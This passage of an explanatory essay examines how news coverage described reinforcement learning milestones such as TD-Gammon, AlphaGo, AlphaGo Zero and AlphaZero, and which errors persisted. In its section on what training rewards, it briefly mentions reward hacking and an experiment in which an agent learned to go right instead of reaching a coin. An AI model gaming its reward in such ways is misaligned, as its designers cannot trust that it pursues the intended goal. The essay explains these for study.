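# How the Press Reported Reinforcement Learning Milestones, and Which Errors Lasted

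## What is reinforcement learning, and what must a news report get right about it?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, a procedure scores its actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In the late 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned from games against itself, but the field took its present shape in the 1980s, when Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton worked out a general theory and many of the basic algorithms. They received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for that work. According to the award announcement (ACM, 2025), the big practical successes came in the past fifteen years, when researchers combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, and the most prominent was the Go program AlphaGo.

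In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Plaat (2026) recalls that after AlphaGo's wins, AI researchers everywhere received invitations to lecture. Audiences asked whether computers had finally become intelligent, and what that would mean for the human race. These questions go far beyond a board game, and whether the coverage helped people answer them depends on whether it got a few fairly simple technical points right.

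### Agents, rewards and practice games

Researchers call the program that chooses actions the *agent*. Its *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action. In a given game position, for example, it might assign 60% to one move, 30% to another and a little to each of the rest. The *reward* is the number that the training procedure uses to score an action or outcome, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training the agent means changing these parameters.

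An agent needs many games to learn from, and it can generate them through *self-play*, by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. The classic early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. One network picked the moves for both sides. It began with random parameters and so played at random, and some early games lasted several thousand moves, while games between people usually take 50 or 60. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro reported that the program learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own within a few thousand games, and learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands.

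In *supervised learning*, by contrast, the training data contain the right answers, and the program learns to reproduce them. Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, learned this way from recorded games by experts.

*Tree search* means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. It is separate from learning, but the two combine well, since a program with good learned judgment can play well while examining fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that its program, AlphaZero, won a match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

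A language model is first trained to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text, a stage called *pretraining*. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. For ChatGPT, people's judgments of its answers guided this second stage. A *reasoning model* such as OpenAI's o1 gets further reinforcement learning that trains it to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

### How a reward changes a program

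The simplest rule for turning rewards into better behavior is the policy-gradient rule:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them, $a$ is the action the agent took, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability the policy gave it, and $R$ is the reward. The step size $\alpha$ sets how large a change to make at once. The baseline $b$ is usually something like the average reward so far, so that an action gains ground only when it did better than usual. The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which to push the parameters to make that action more likely. (Why the logarithm? It amounts to dividing by the action's probability. Without that, moves the agent already favors would gain simply because they come up more often.)

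Suppose an agent has two moves, A and B, each with one parameter that starts at zero. The policy turns the parameters into probabilities by the formula $\pi(A) = e^{\theta_A}/(e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B})$, which gives 50% each. The agent plays A and wins. With a reward of 1, a baseline of 0 and a step size of 1, the gradient is $1-0.5 = 0.5$ for A's parameter and $-0.5$ for B's. The parameters become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5})$, or about 73%. A second win with A would raise it to about 82%. With a baseline of 0.5, the first win would have raised the probability of A only to 62%, and a loss instead, with reward 0, would have lowered it to 38%.

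This rule is cruder than the word "learning" suggests. If a move was a blunder that the opponent failed to punish, its probability still goes up. In a long game, the plain rule uses one result to reinforce dozens of moves, including bad ones, and good moves become more likely than bad ones only over many games. Versions of this rule trained the video-game agent OpenAI Five and the reasoning model R1. Other milestones used related methods. TD-Gammon learned to predict the outcome from each position by adjusting each prediction toward the next one, and it played the move with the best predicted outcome.

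The reward $R$ appears in the formula for changing the parameters and nowhere in the policy, which takes in a position and puts out probabilities. So the agent need not receive the reward at all. Sam Ringer pressed the point in a 2022 essay, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, against the familiar comparison with a dog that learns to sit for biscuits. Ringer's own comparison is grimmer: ask a hundred dogs to sit, breed from the ones that do, kill the others, and repeat. Eventually you have dogs that sit, and no dog has ever had a biscuit. (This isn't perfect either, since training usually alters one network step by step instead of picking among a hundred.)

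ACM's announcement, like most textbooks, describes reward as a signal that the agent receives. This is accurate when "agent" includes the learning procedure, as it usually does in textbooks, because that procedure uses the reward. But a newspaper reader will picture the finished player collecting points and enjoying them. Alex Turner made a similar argument earlier in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and sensibly limited it to policy-gradient methods without a built-in model of the world. Designers can also feed a score to an agent as an input, and some do. Whether a trained agent has goals of any sort is a separate dispute.

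### The milestones

| Date | System | What happened | Part played by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1995 | TD-Gammon (IBM) | Came close to the best human backgammon players | Self-play |
| 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | Beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov | None |
| 2013 | Atari agent (DeepMind) | Learned video games from the screen image | Game score as reward |
| 2015 | Atari agent, extended version | One method learned 49 games | Game score as reward |
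| 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 | Self-play, after supervised learning on human games; tree search |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0 | Self-play and tree search, without human games |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Beat leading programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go | Self-play and tree search |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 | Self-play |
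| 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II | Supervised learning on human games, then play against other versions of itself |
| 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Brought reasoning models to wide notice | A stage after pretraining |
| 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | Matched o1 on many tests, with its parameters free to download | A stage after pretraining |
| 2026 | AI mathematics results | Produced computer-checked proofs of long-open problems | One stage in building the models |

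Deep Blue was the major story of a machine beating a human before AlphaGo, but it was not an example of reinforcement learning. It searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them with features that people had worked out by hand, an architecture that Silver and colleagues describe as very similar to Stockfish's. Plaat lists Deep Blue beside TD-Gammon, Atari and AlphaGo among the field's eye-catching advances, which is reasonable in a textbook that uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning for planning as well as for learning. The same grouping in a newspaper would leave readers thinking that Deep Blue taught itself chess.

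### Four checks

Most of what can go wrong in a report on one of these systems comes to light under four questions.

1. What human input went in?
2. What did the training reward?
3. Under what conditions did the contest take place?
4. How far does the result carry beyond the task?

TD-Gammon is a good first test case because Tesauro documented it in unusual detail. Tech Monitor, a trade outlet, reported that the program had learned backgammon "from scratch", well enough to beat experts. The outlet described the mechanism fairly well, saying that the program had the rules and the board, played against itself, and adjusted its values up after wins and down after losses.

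Tesauro trained TD-Gammon both with and without hand-made features, and "from scratch" is accurate only for the version without them. Given only the raw position of the pieces, the best network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. This was a remarkable result, about equal to Neurogammon, which was trained on expert play. The program that went on to play the masters also used Neurogammon's hand-made features, which measure what experts look for in a position, and these lifted it far above every earlier program. TD-Gammon also did not learn when to double the stakes, an important part of the game. Tesauro used a formula from the 1970s for that.

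A hurried reporter could easily have missed TD-Gammon's hand-made features. Tesauro put the self-teaching in the title of *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* and wrote in the abstract's first sentence that the program learned "solely by playing against itself", but he didn't mention the features until three sentences later. Silver and Hassabis (2017) made a similar claim with the subtitle of *AlphaGo Zero*, "Starting from scratch", but their program's only input was the stones on the board, so similar wording covered quite different amounts of human help.

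The Decoder's article *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* rightly credited reinforcement learning with both AlphaGo and today's reasoning models. But TD-Gammon's network started from random numbers, while a reasoning model is first pretrained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. A report that leaves out this pretraining will make reinforcement learning look like the source of everything the model can do.

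A reporter needs to know exactly what earned an agent its reward, which may differ from what the designers had in mind. TD-Gammon's final signal distinguished an ordinary win from a gammon, which counts double, so its training favored expected points over the chance of winning. Saying that it was rewarded for winning is therefore slightly wrong, but the difference can be larger. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that Ringer describes, an agent in a simple video game was rewarded for reaching a coin, which always sat at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. "It learned to collect coins" would have been a natural headline, and every training run would have supported it. Designers also run into *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high score in a way they never intended.

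Tech Monitor's claim that TD-Gammon beat experts is true in the sense that it won games against them, but it narrowly lost each series. The first version lost by 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. The second lost by 7 points over 38 exhibition games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. The third lost by a single point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie, who trailed until the last game.

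DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) says that TD-Gammon's approach had been able to "outperform the best human backgammon players" twenty years earlier. The match record neither shows this nor quite refutes it, since 40 games with dice settle very little. Its opponent, Robertie, thought the program would be the favorite over a long session because it never got tired. A careful report would say that TD-Gammon had drawn roughly level with the best players. Reporters often get their history from researchers, who can also overstate results.

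Reports tend not to distinguish between what else a trained program can do and what else its training method can be used for. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate copy for each, so the method worked across all three games even though each trained program played only one. Sometimes a trained skill does transfer to a new setting. ACM cites a robot hand that learned to handle a Rubik's Cube entirely in simulation and then handled one in the physical world.

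Tesauro was cautious on this point. Backgammon's dice expose a learning program to varied positions, and its pieces mostly move forward, so even random games end. A computer can also simulate as many games as it likes, while a program trained on a financial market has limited historical data. Chess and Go have no dice, and Tesauro guessed that they would be harder for a similar system to learn. That was a sound judgment in 1995, and computer Go stayed at amateur level for years, but a reporter who presented it as a permanent limit on self-play would have been wrong by 2017.

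## What did the press say when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol?

Until January 27, 2016, computers played Go only at an amateur level, as far as the public knew. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. That day DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, five games to none. Fan had played the games at DeepMind's headquarters in October 2015 under a non-disclosure agreement. Six weeks after the announcement, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean who held 18 world titles, at a hotel in Seoul and won four games to one.

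Reporters got the scores right, and several described Fan's defeat carefully. The BBC put "breakthrough" in quotation marks in its headline, *Google achieves AI 'breakthrough' by beating Go champion*, and its reporter credited the word to an independent expert. Clark (2016) wrote that the software could beat "some professional human players", a more modest claim than the headline, *Google Computers Defeat Human Players at 2,500-Year-Old Board Game of Go*.

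Other outlets overstated Fan's strength. Fortune ran the headline *Google's AI Has Defeated a World-Class Chinese "Go" Player* (Brueck, 2016), though Wired placed him 633rd in the world, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. By March he had climbed to about 300th, and he said the games against AlphaGo had improved his play. Scientific American reported in *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* that AlphaGo had "mastered" the game, and *Nature* used the same verb in its news headline.

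In January, "mastered" was premature. The ratings in DeepMind's research paper put AlphaGo well below Lee, as Minocher (2024) points out in *The technological drama of AI*, and Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two an equal chance. The word was fair after the match in Seoul, but by then it described a different AlphaGo from the one Fan had faced, which was trained on games by strong amateurs. For the match with Lee, DeepMind added professional games to the training data and changed the hardware.

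### What went into AlphaGo

On the day of the announcement, DeepMind published its method in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which describes the program that beat Fan. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains the method in the order DeepMind built it, and that order matters for judging the headlines.

DeepMind first used supervised learning to train a policy network on about 30 million moves that strong human players had made on an online Go server. Its probabilities therefore estimated what such a player would do, and Dean calls it the imitation policy. Without any search, the network won 11% of its games against Pachi, a free Go program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs.

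DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of the policy. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it after each game with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient rule. After more than a million training games, it won 85% of its games against Pachi.

Next, the improved policy played another 30 million games against itself, and DeepMind used them to train a second network, the *value network*, to evaluate positions. The researchers took a single position $s$ from each game and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error $(z - v(s))^2$, where $z$ is the final result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $v(s)$ is the network's prediction. The trained network estimated who would win from a given position if the self-play policy played both sides.

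During a real game AlphaGo combined these pieces in a tree search. It ran a great many simulated continuations from the current position, and at each step of each one it followed the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result so far of the continuations that went through move $a$. $P(a)$ is the probability the imitation policy gives to the move, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries at that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that strong humans would favor and that the search has not yet tried much. AlphaGo scored the positions it reached using the value network and the results of fast simulated games played to the end. When its thinking time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

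AlphaGo's search used move probabilities from the policy trained to imitate human games, rather than from the stronger policy produced by self-play. The human games therefore gave training a starting point and also influenced which moves AlphaGo explored on every turn of the match with Lee.

### "Computer teaches itself"

On January 28 The Times of London ran its report under the headline "Computer teaches itself to master the world's most complicated game", according to the list of coverage in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui*. The South China Morning Post reported that AlphaGo "honed its own skills" by trial and error, playing millions of games against itself. Those games did improve it enormously, but it had begun by copying human players. A reader would wrongly conclude that the computer had worked out Go alone.

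Nobody had to dig for the human games. In the third sentence of their abstract in *Nature*, Silver and colleagues name supervised learning on expert games alongside self-play. DeepMind's messages to the wider public were less helpful. After the match in Seoul its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Google's blog that AlphaGo had used "deep learning and reinforcement learning", and that DeepMind's aim was AI that "can learn on its own". Hassabis did not mention the 30 million moves. (To be fair, the same post plainly says that AlphaGo was a long way from a machine with the full range of human abilities.)

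The better account appeared during the match, on a computer science blog. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) credits imitation with the main gain over earlier programs, which had used simulated self-play for ten years and stayed far below professional strength. The Daily Telegraph came close by accident with "Robot wins mind game by playing like a human". AlphaGo was a program, not a robot, but DeepMind had first trained it to play like a human. In the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*, Jon Diamond, who had reviewed the games, found it hard to tell which side was the computer.

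The account of AlphaGo as self-taught lasted. *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* (吳, 2026) is a Taiwanese news report from November 28, 2026 on DeepMind's progress from board games to science. It explained AlphaGo as a product of deep learning and a core logic of self-play and autonomous learning and, like earlier reports, left out the human games AlphaGo had trained on. 吳 also traced AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, to this logic, but Dean doubts that AlphaFold inherited its concepts from AlphaGo.

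*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, a 2022 research paper, also wrongly attributes AlphaGo's unconventional play to learning "with little or no reliance" on human games. That was true of its successor, AlphaGo Zero, but not of the program that beat Lee. One sentence earlier, the paper cites AlphaGo's estimate that a human would have played one famous move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could make that estimate only because it had learned from human games.

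Some reports erred in the other direction. Banks (2016), in *Go wins for Google AI program*, wrote in Physics World that "the brute force of computation" had won the match. AlphaGo did use a lot of hardware, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors according to The Economist, as cited by Wikipedia. But brute force means trying every possibility, which no one can do in Go. A game lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, and Dean calculates that this produces a tree of roughly $10^{360}$ positions, compared with an estimated $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. AlphaGo won because it used neural networks to choose which tiny part of that tree to search.

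The South China Morning Post reported the opposite view, that Go takes "intuition rather than brute processing power", and credited it to AlphaGo's makers. "Intuition" is defensible as a loose name for what the networks do. A *Nature* editorial of the same week, "Digital Intuition", went much further and declared that such a machine "becomes an oracle" whose pronouncements people must believe. Minocher objects that the editors left out the hardware, the other software and the tens of millions of human moves, and that nobody in the Go world had to take AlphaGo on faith. The Korean Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary top rank only after it had beaten Lee and professionals had analysed its games in detail.

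### Move 37

The most famous move of the match was the 37th stone of the second game, counting both players' stones. AlphaGo abandoned a group it had been building and played just beneath a single white stone of Lee's in another part of the board. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, repeated Wired reporter Cade Metz's account that the commentators could not begin to judge the move. Fan Hui told Metz: "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move." Lee lost the game. He later said that AlphaGo had seemed to be a matter of probability calculation until this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

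DeepMind's Hassabis then wrote in a post that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Dean explains that this figure comes from the imitation policy, a network trained to predict human moves. It is an estimate that strong players like those in the training data would almost never play there.

AlphaGo's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37 does not mean that the move was good. Most of the 250 or so moves available in a typical position are poor, and a network that predicts strong players well will give many of them tiny probabilities too. A beginner's blunder could easily get 1 in 10,000. The estimate is also rough, because the training data contains few examples of very rare moves.

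AlphaGo came to play a move that its own policy rated so unlikely because its search formula gives each move a bonus that shrinks as the move is tried more. Suppose that $c$ is 1 and the search has made 10,000 tries. A favorite with a probability of 50% and 5,000 tries gets a bonus of $0.5 \times 100/5001$, or about 0.01. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets $0.0001 \times 100/1$, which is also 0.01. (AlphaGo's real settings differed, but the principle is the same.) So the search eventually tries even a very unlikely move. If the continuations go well, the move's $Q$ rises, and the search keeps returning to it until it has more tries than the favorite.

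Lee's contrast between calculation and creativity doesn't quite hold, because AlphaGo found the move by calculating. Whether the move was creative depends on what the word means. If a creative move is one that is strong and new to experts, move 37 has a good claim, and Lee was as well placed as anyone to judge it. If creativity requires an intention or a feeling for beauty, the number isn't evidence either way. Hassabis still uses the word, and *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes move 37 as "a single creative play". In the documentary about the match, however, one of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

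Journalists had already used this vocabulary for Deep Blue, a machine that did not learn. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer on the machine's win in the second game against Kasparov in 1997: "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." Metz's readers in 2016, by contrast, marveled that a machine had not played like a human.

Some accounts also got Lee's reaction to move 37 wrong. Blay's *Some questions after move 37* (2016), a blog post from the week of the match, says Lee left the room in response to the move and stayed away for 15 minutes. But Lee had gone out for a smoke before AlphaGo played it. Minocher credits this correction to Sormani's *Interfacing AlphaGo* (2023) and notes that other scholars had also put the break after the move. Lee then took more than 12 minutes to answer, so the move did surprise him.

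Sormani closely examined the video of the livestream, including how the move was played on the board, a commentator's "ooh", and the remarks that followed. A person had to put AlphaGo's stones on the board, and experts had to tell viewers that they were seeing something extraordinary. Sormani concludes that reports of "superhuman intelligence" depended on this staging and also hid it. The study covers one move in one broadcast. It explains how the move came to look momentous, but gives no reason to think that the move was weak.

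In the fourth game, Lee turned a losing position around with move 78, a white stone wedged between two black ones, and AlphaGo began to play badly. IT Brew (2025) reported that David Silver, who led the research, cancelled the next day's plans so that the team could look for a bug, but they found none. "The bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous move," the team member Ioannis Antonoglou told the outlet. Hassabis's post gives move 78 the same odds as move 37, 1 in 10,000, so the number is as much proof of Lee's creativity as of AlphaGo's. The low odds may also help to explain why AlphaGo then played badly, since a search guided by the imitation policy spends little effort on replies that the policy rates as very unlikely for a human.

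### What media scholars found

*Framing* is the selection and emphasis that convey what an event means. Curran, Sun and Hong, cited by Minocher, used counts and close reading to compare how Chinese and American newspapers framed AlphaGo. The Chinese press was more likely to present it as unthreatening. The researchers attributed this to differences in culture and in understanding of Go, which is plausible, but comparing articles can't easily separate culture from other differences between the two countries' newspapers.

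Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compared the 1997 and 2016 matches using newspapers, magazines, books, live broadcasts and documentaries. Bory argues that IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle with humankind, while DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a transparent, un-humanlike partner. This account fits DeepMind's messages well but the coverage less well. Hassabis called the victory "really a human achievement" and wrote that Lee and the team had pushed each other toward new ideas. But he also conceded in his post that the match was widely billed as "man vs. machine", and a Chinese hashtag with that phrase drew 200 million page views. Minocher adds that AlphaGo was hardly transparent, since the public had no access to it, and that it also relied heavily on hardware.

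Binder (2024), in *Technology as (Dis-)Enchantment. AlphaGo and the Meaning-Making of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the stories people told about AlphaGo online. Some expressed awe, either hopeful or fearful, and others explained the awe away. Binder finds that the games themselves and the audience's expectations both helped to drive the main storyline. This suggests that DeepMind's publicists did not control the whole story, since they could not have planned events such as Lee's move 78.

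Minocher complains that even critical scholars relied on press coverage and company statements, and so repeated the company's choice of what mattered and overlooked Go players. Minocher instead read 837 posts about AlphaGo from an online Go forum, along with the American Go Association's newsletters. In January 2016, while journalists were writing about mastery, players on the forum were saying that Fan was not the opponent who counted. They judged better than the journalists what five games against him could prove, though many also doubted that AlphaGo would beat Lee.

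Krašovec (2025) makes a different objection to the critics in *The AI effect today*, arguing that before 2016 people thought Go demanded creative intuition, and that they demoted it to a puzzle once a machine had won. One example is the scholar Kate Crawford, who wrote of such programs, "This is not magic; it is statistical analysis at scale." Krašovec replies that a computational explanation doesn't show that something is unintelligent, any more than a description of Lee's neurons would. That seems right. Crawford also writes that game programs find surprising moves because they play and analyze millions of games, but she leaves out the human games, as The Times did. Her explanation fits AlphaGo Zero better than the program that beat Lee.

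## What did "without human knowledge" and "in four hours" leave out?

In October 2017, nineteen months after the match in Seoul, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that had never studied a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. In December its successor, AlphaZero, beat one of the strongest chess programs, and reporters wrote that it had taught itself chess in four hours. Both phrases came from DeepMind's researchers and had real results behind them, but the problem was mostly what readers could assume from them.

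### How AlphaGo Zero trained

AlphaGo Zero replaced the first AlphaGo's policy and value networks with a single network. The network takes in a position and the moves just before it, and outputs $p$, a probability for every possible move, and $v$, a prediction of the result from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (that player wins). Its parameters start at random, so both outputs are useless at first.

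Training runs in a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by $p$ and $v$ and by almost the same formula as in the first AlphaGo.
2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi$. The program picks its move from these.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Call the result $z$, which is 1 or −1.
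4. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. The third, with a small constant $c$, keeps the parameters from growing large, which helps stop the network from merely memorizing its games.

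Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds good continuations after it and uses 800 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. Then $\pi$ for the move is 50%, and training pushes the network's 10% toward that value. Unlike the plain policy-gradient rule, which credits every move of a won game equally, AlphaGo Zero's method corrects each move separately. In this way it resembles supervised learning, except that the examples come from the program's own search instead of from people.

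This can start from nothing because, near the end of a game, the simulations reach finished positions, which the rules can score. Even a search guided by an untrained network therefore finds some good moves there. The network learns to imitate them, so the next search begins with better guesses.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. That network beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master's training had started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

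To test what human games contribute, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. So the central claim that a program could surpass every human player at Go without seeing a human game was sound.

### From "no human games" to "no human input"

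In the announcement, Silver and Hassabis described superhuman performance "with no human input" as a long-standing ambition of AI research, and AlphaGo Zero as "a significant step" toward it. Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* treated the ambition as achieved, reporting that the program had mastered the game "with no human input or manipulation".

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* also got the amount of training wrong, saying near the top that the program had learned from "a million random moves". If a Go game lasts around 150 moves, the 4.9 million training games contained more than 700 million moves. The moves weren't random either, except near the start of training, because the program ran a search before each one. The writer had the right figure, since the article later mentions roughly 5 million training games.

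Smithsonian magazine gave AlphaGo Zero's score against AlphaGo Master as 100–0, evidently confusing it with the score against the older version. It also repeated a comparison from Agence France-Presse, in which the earlier AlphaGo had 48 processing units (TPUs, which Google designs for neural networks) and trained for months, while AlphaGo Zero had only 4 and trained for three days. Those counts cover only the chips each program used to play, and training took far more. Yuandong Tian, whose group at Facebook set out to rebuild the method, estimated in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that one graphics processor would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games, so generating them in three days would take about 1,900 processors.

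DeepMind's announcement encouraged this mistake. It included a chart comparing the versions by the power consumption of the hardware they used in matches, with a caption about AlphaGo becoming "progressively more efficient". Silver also told Agence France-Presse that algorithms mattered much more than massive computation. That fairly explains why AlphaGo Zero improved on its predecessors, but alongside the figure of four chips it suggests that anyone with a good desktop computer could have trained the program.

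NPR's report, which the Boston broadcaster WGBH carried, was the best of these early ones. It gave the right number of games, explained that the program had received the rules, and quoted an outside critic. It also quoted Silver saying that the program learned "without any human knowledge, without any human data", though only the claim about data is strictly true.

### What people still supplied

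The paper's abstract is more precise than its title. It excludes human data, guidance, and "domain knowledge beyond game rules", but the title and most headlines left out the last three words. In the methods section, Silver and colleagues list what the program was given, including the choice of network and the tuning. AlphaZero was given somewhat less.

| Input | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
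| Rules of the game | Available to the program, including inside its search | Same |
| Board layout | Network input in the shape of the 19 × 19 grid | Network input in the shape of each game's board |
| Symmetry | Rotated and mirrored copies of each position | None |
| Search method | Tree search, designed by people | Same |
| Network design | A type from image recognition | Same design for all three games |
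| Search settings | Automatic tuning on networks from earlier runs | AlphaGo Zero's settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random exploration |

The symmetry entry refers to the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so the researchers could make eight training examples out of one. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move only forward.

Some of these inputs made the programs much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The finished AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Without tree search, when it simply played the move its network rated most probable, it scored 3,055, slightly less than the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. The researchers also trained four network designs on the same set of games to compare them. Switching to the newer type of network added more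 than 600 points, and merging the two old networks into one added around 600 more. People chose all of this, although none of it is advice about Go. The celebrated three days also exclude the preliminary run that the researchers used to tune the search.

### Marcus's objection

NPR's critic was Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, who said that human knowledge had gone into building the algorithm. Marcus (2018) develops this argument in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputing the phrase *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, which DeepMind's paper uses repeatedly. He treats an agent's abilities as a function of four things, $f(a, r, k, e)$: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have $r$ and $k$ at zero and $a$ close to it. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search belongs under $a$, the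 board grid and the rules under $r$, and the use of the board's symmetries partly under $k$, so none of the three is zero.

Marcus then compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, which had no rules, symmetries or search, and no game-specific inputs beyond the screen, the score and the joystick. If that agent could not have learned Go to the same level, then AlphaGo Zero's strength came partly from what people had added. Marcus speculates that DeepMind tried the agent on Go and didn't report its failure, but his argument doesn't depend on this. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), DeepMind's paper on a later program, describes methods of the Atari kind as "far from the state of the art" in games like chess and Go. Marcus concludes that AlphaGo demonstrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with", the opposite of what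 the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper suggests.

DeepMind had already answered the short version of this objection, telling NPR that "nothing in the AlphaGo Zero algorithm is specific to the game of Go". That was too strong in October 2017, when the program still relied on the symmetries of a Go board. By December it was nearly true of AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without using symmetries and with the same network design and search settings for every game. AlphaZero also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *Science*, defined *tabula rasa* as "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". Its evidence was that one algorithm had worked in several games.

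The two sides are partly talking about different things. None of the inputs in the table contains any strategy. Someone who knows the rules of Go and the shape of the board, and has resolved to think ahead, still doesn't know how to play well. AlphaGo Zero learned the rest, including standard corner sequences that professionals had refined over generations. DeepMind's claim is true in this sense, which is the one Go players cared about most. But Marcus is right to object to the phrase "without human knowledge", which suggests that the programmers needed to know nothing, even though Fan Hui, the European champion, co-wrote the paper.

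Marcus's second point matters more for what readers took away. Success with one set of built-in parts on two-player board games, where both sides see everything, doesn't show that the same parts would work on other problems. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board or try to lose on purpose, while the program might have to train again from scratch. Plaat makes a similar qualification, crediting AlphaZero with a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games". Some of the October coverage had included this caveat. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Axios that it wasn't clear how widely the method would apply, since Go has defined rules and a street full of unpredictable pedestrians doesn't.

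### Behind the four hours

The Guardian reported AlphaZero's chess result under the headline *AlphaZero AI beats champion chess program after teaching itself in four hours*, and wrote that the program "took just four hours to learn the rules to chess". The World Economic Forum (2017) published the same claim. It is wrong, because AlphaZero had the rules before its first game and spent the four hours learning to play well.

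The "four hours" figure comes from a graph in the December 2017 preprint. Silver and colleagues trained the chess network for nine hours and tracked its rating in games played at one second a move. After four hours, its rating passed that of Stockfish, the champion program. But the network that played the 100-game match, at one minute a move, had trained for the full nine hours.

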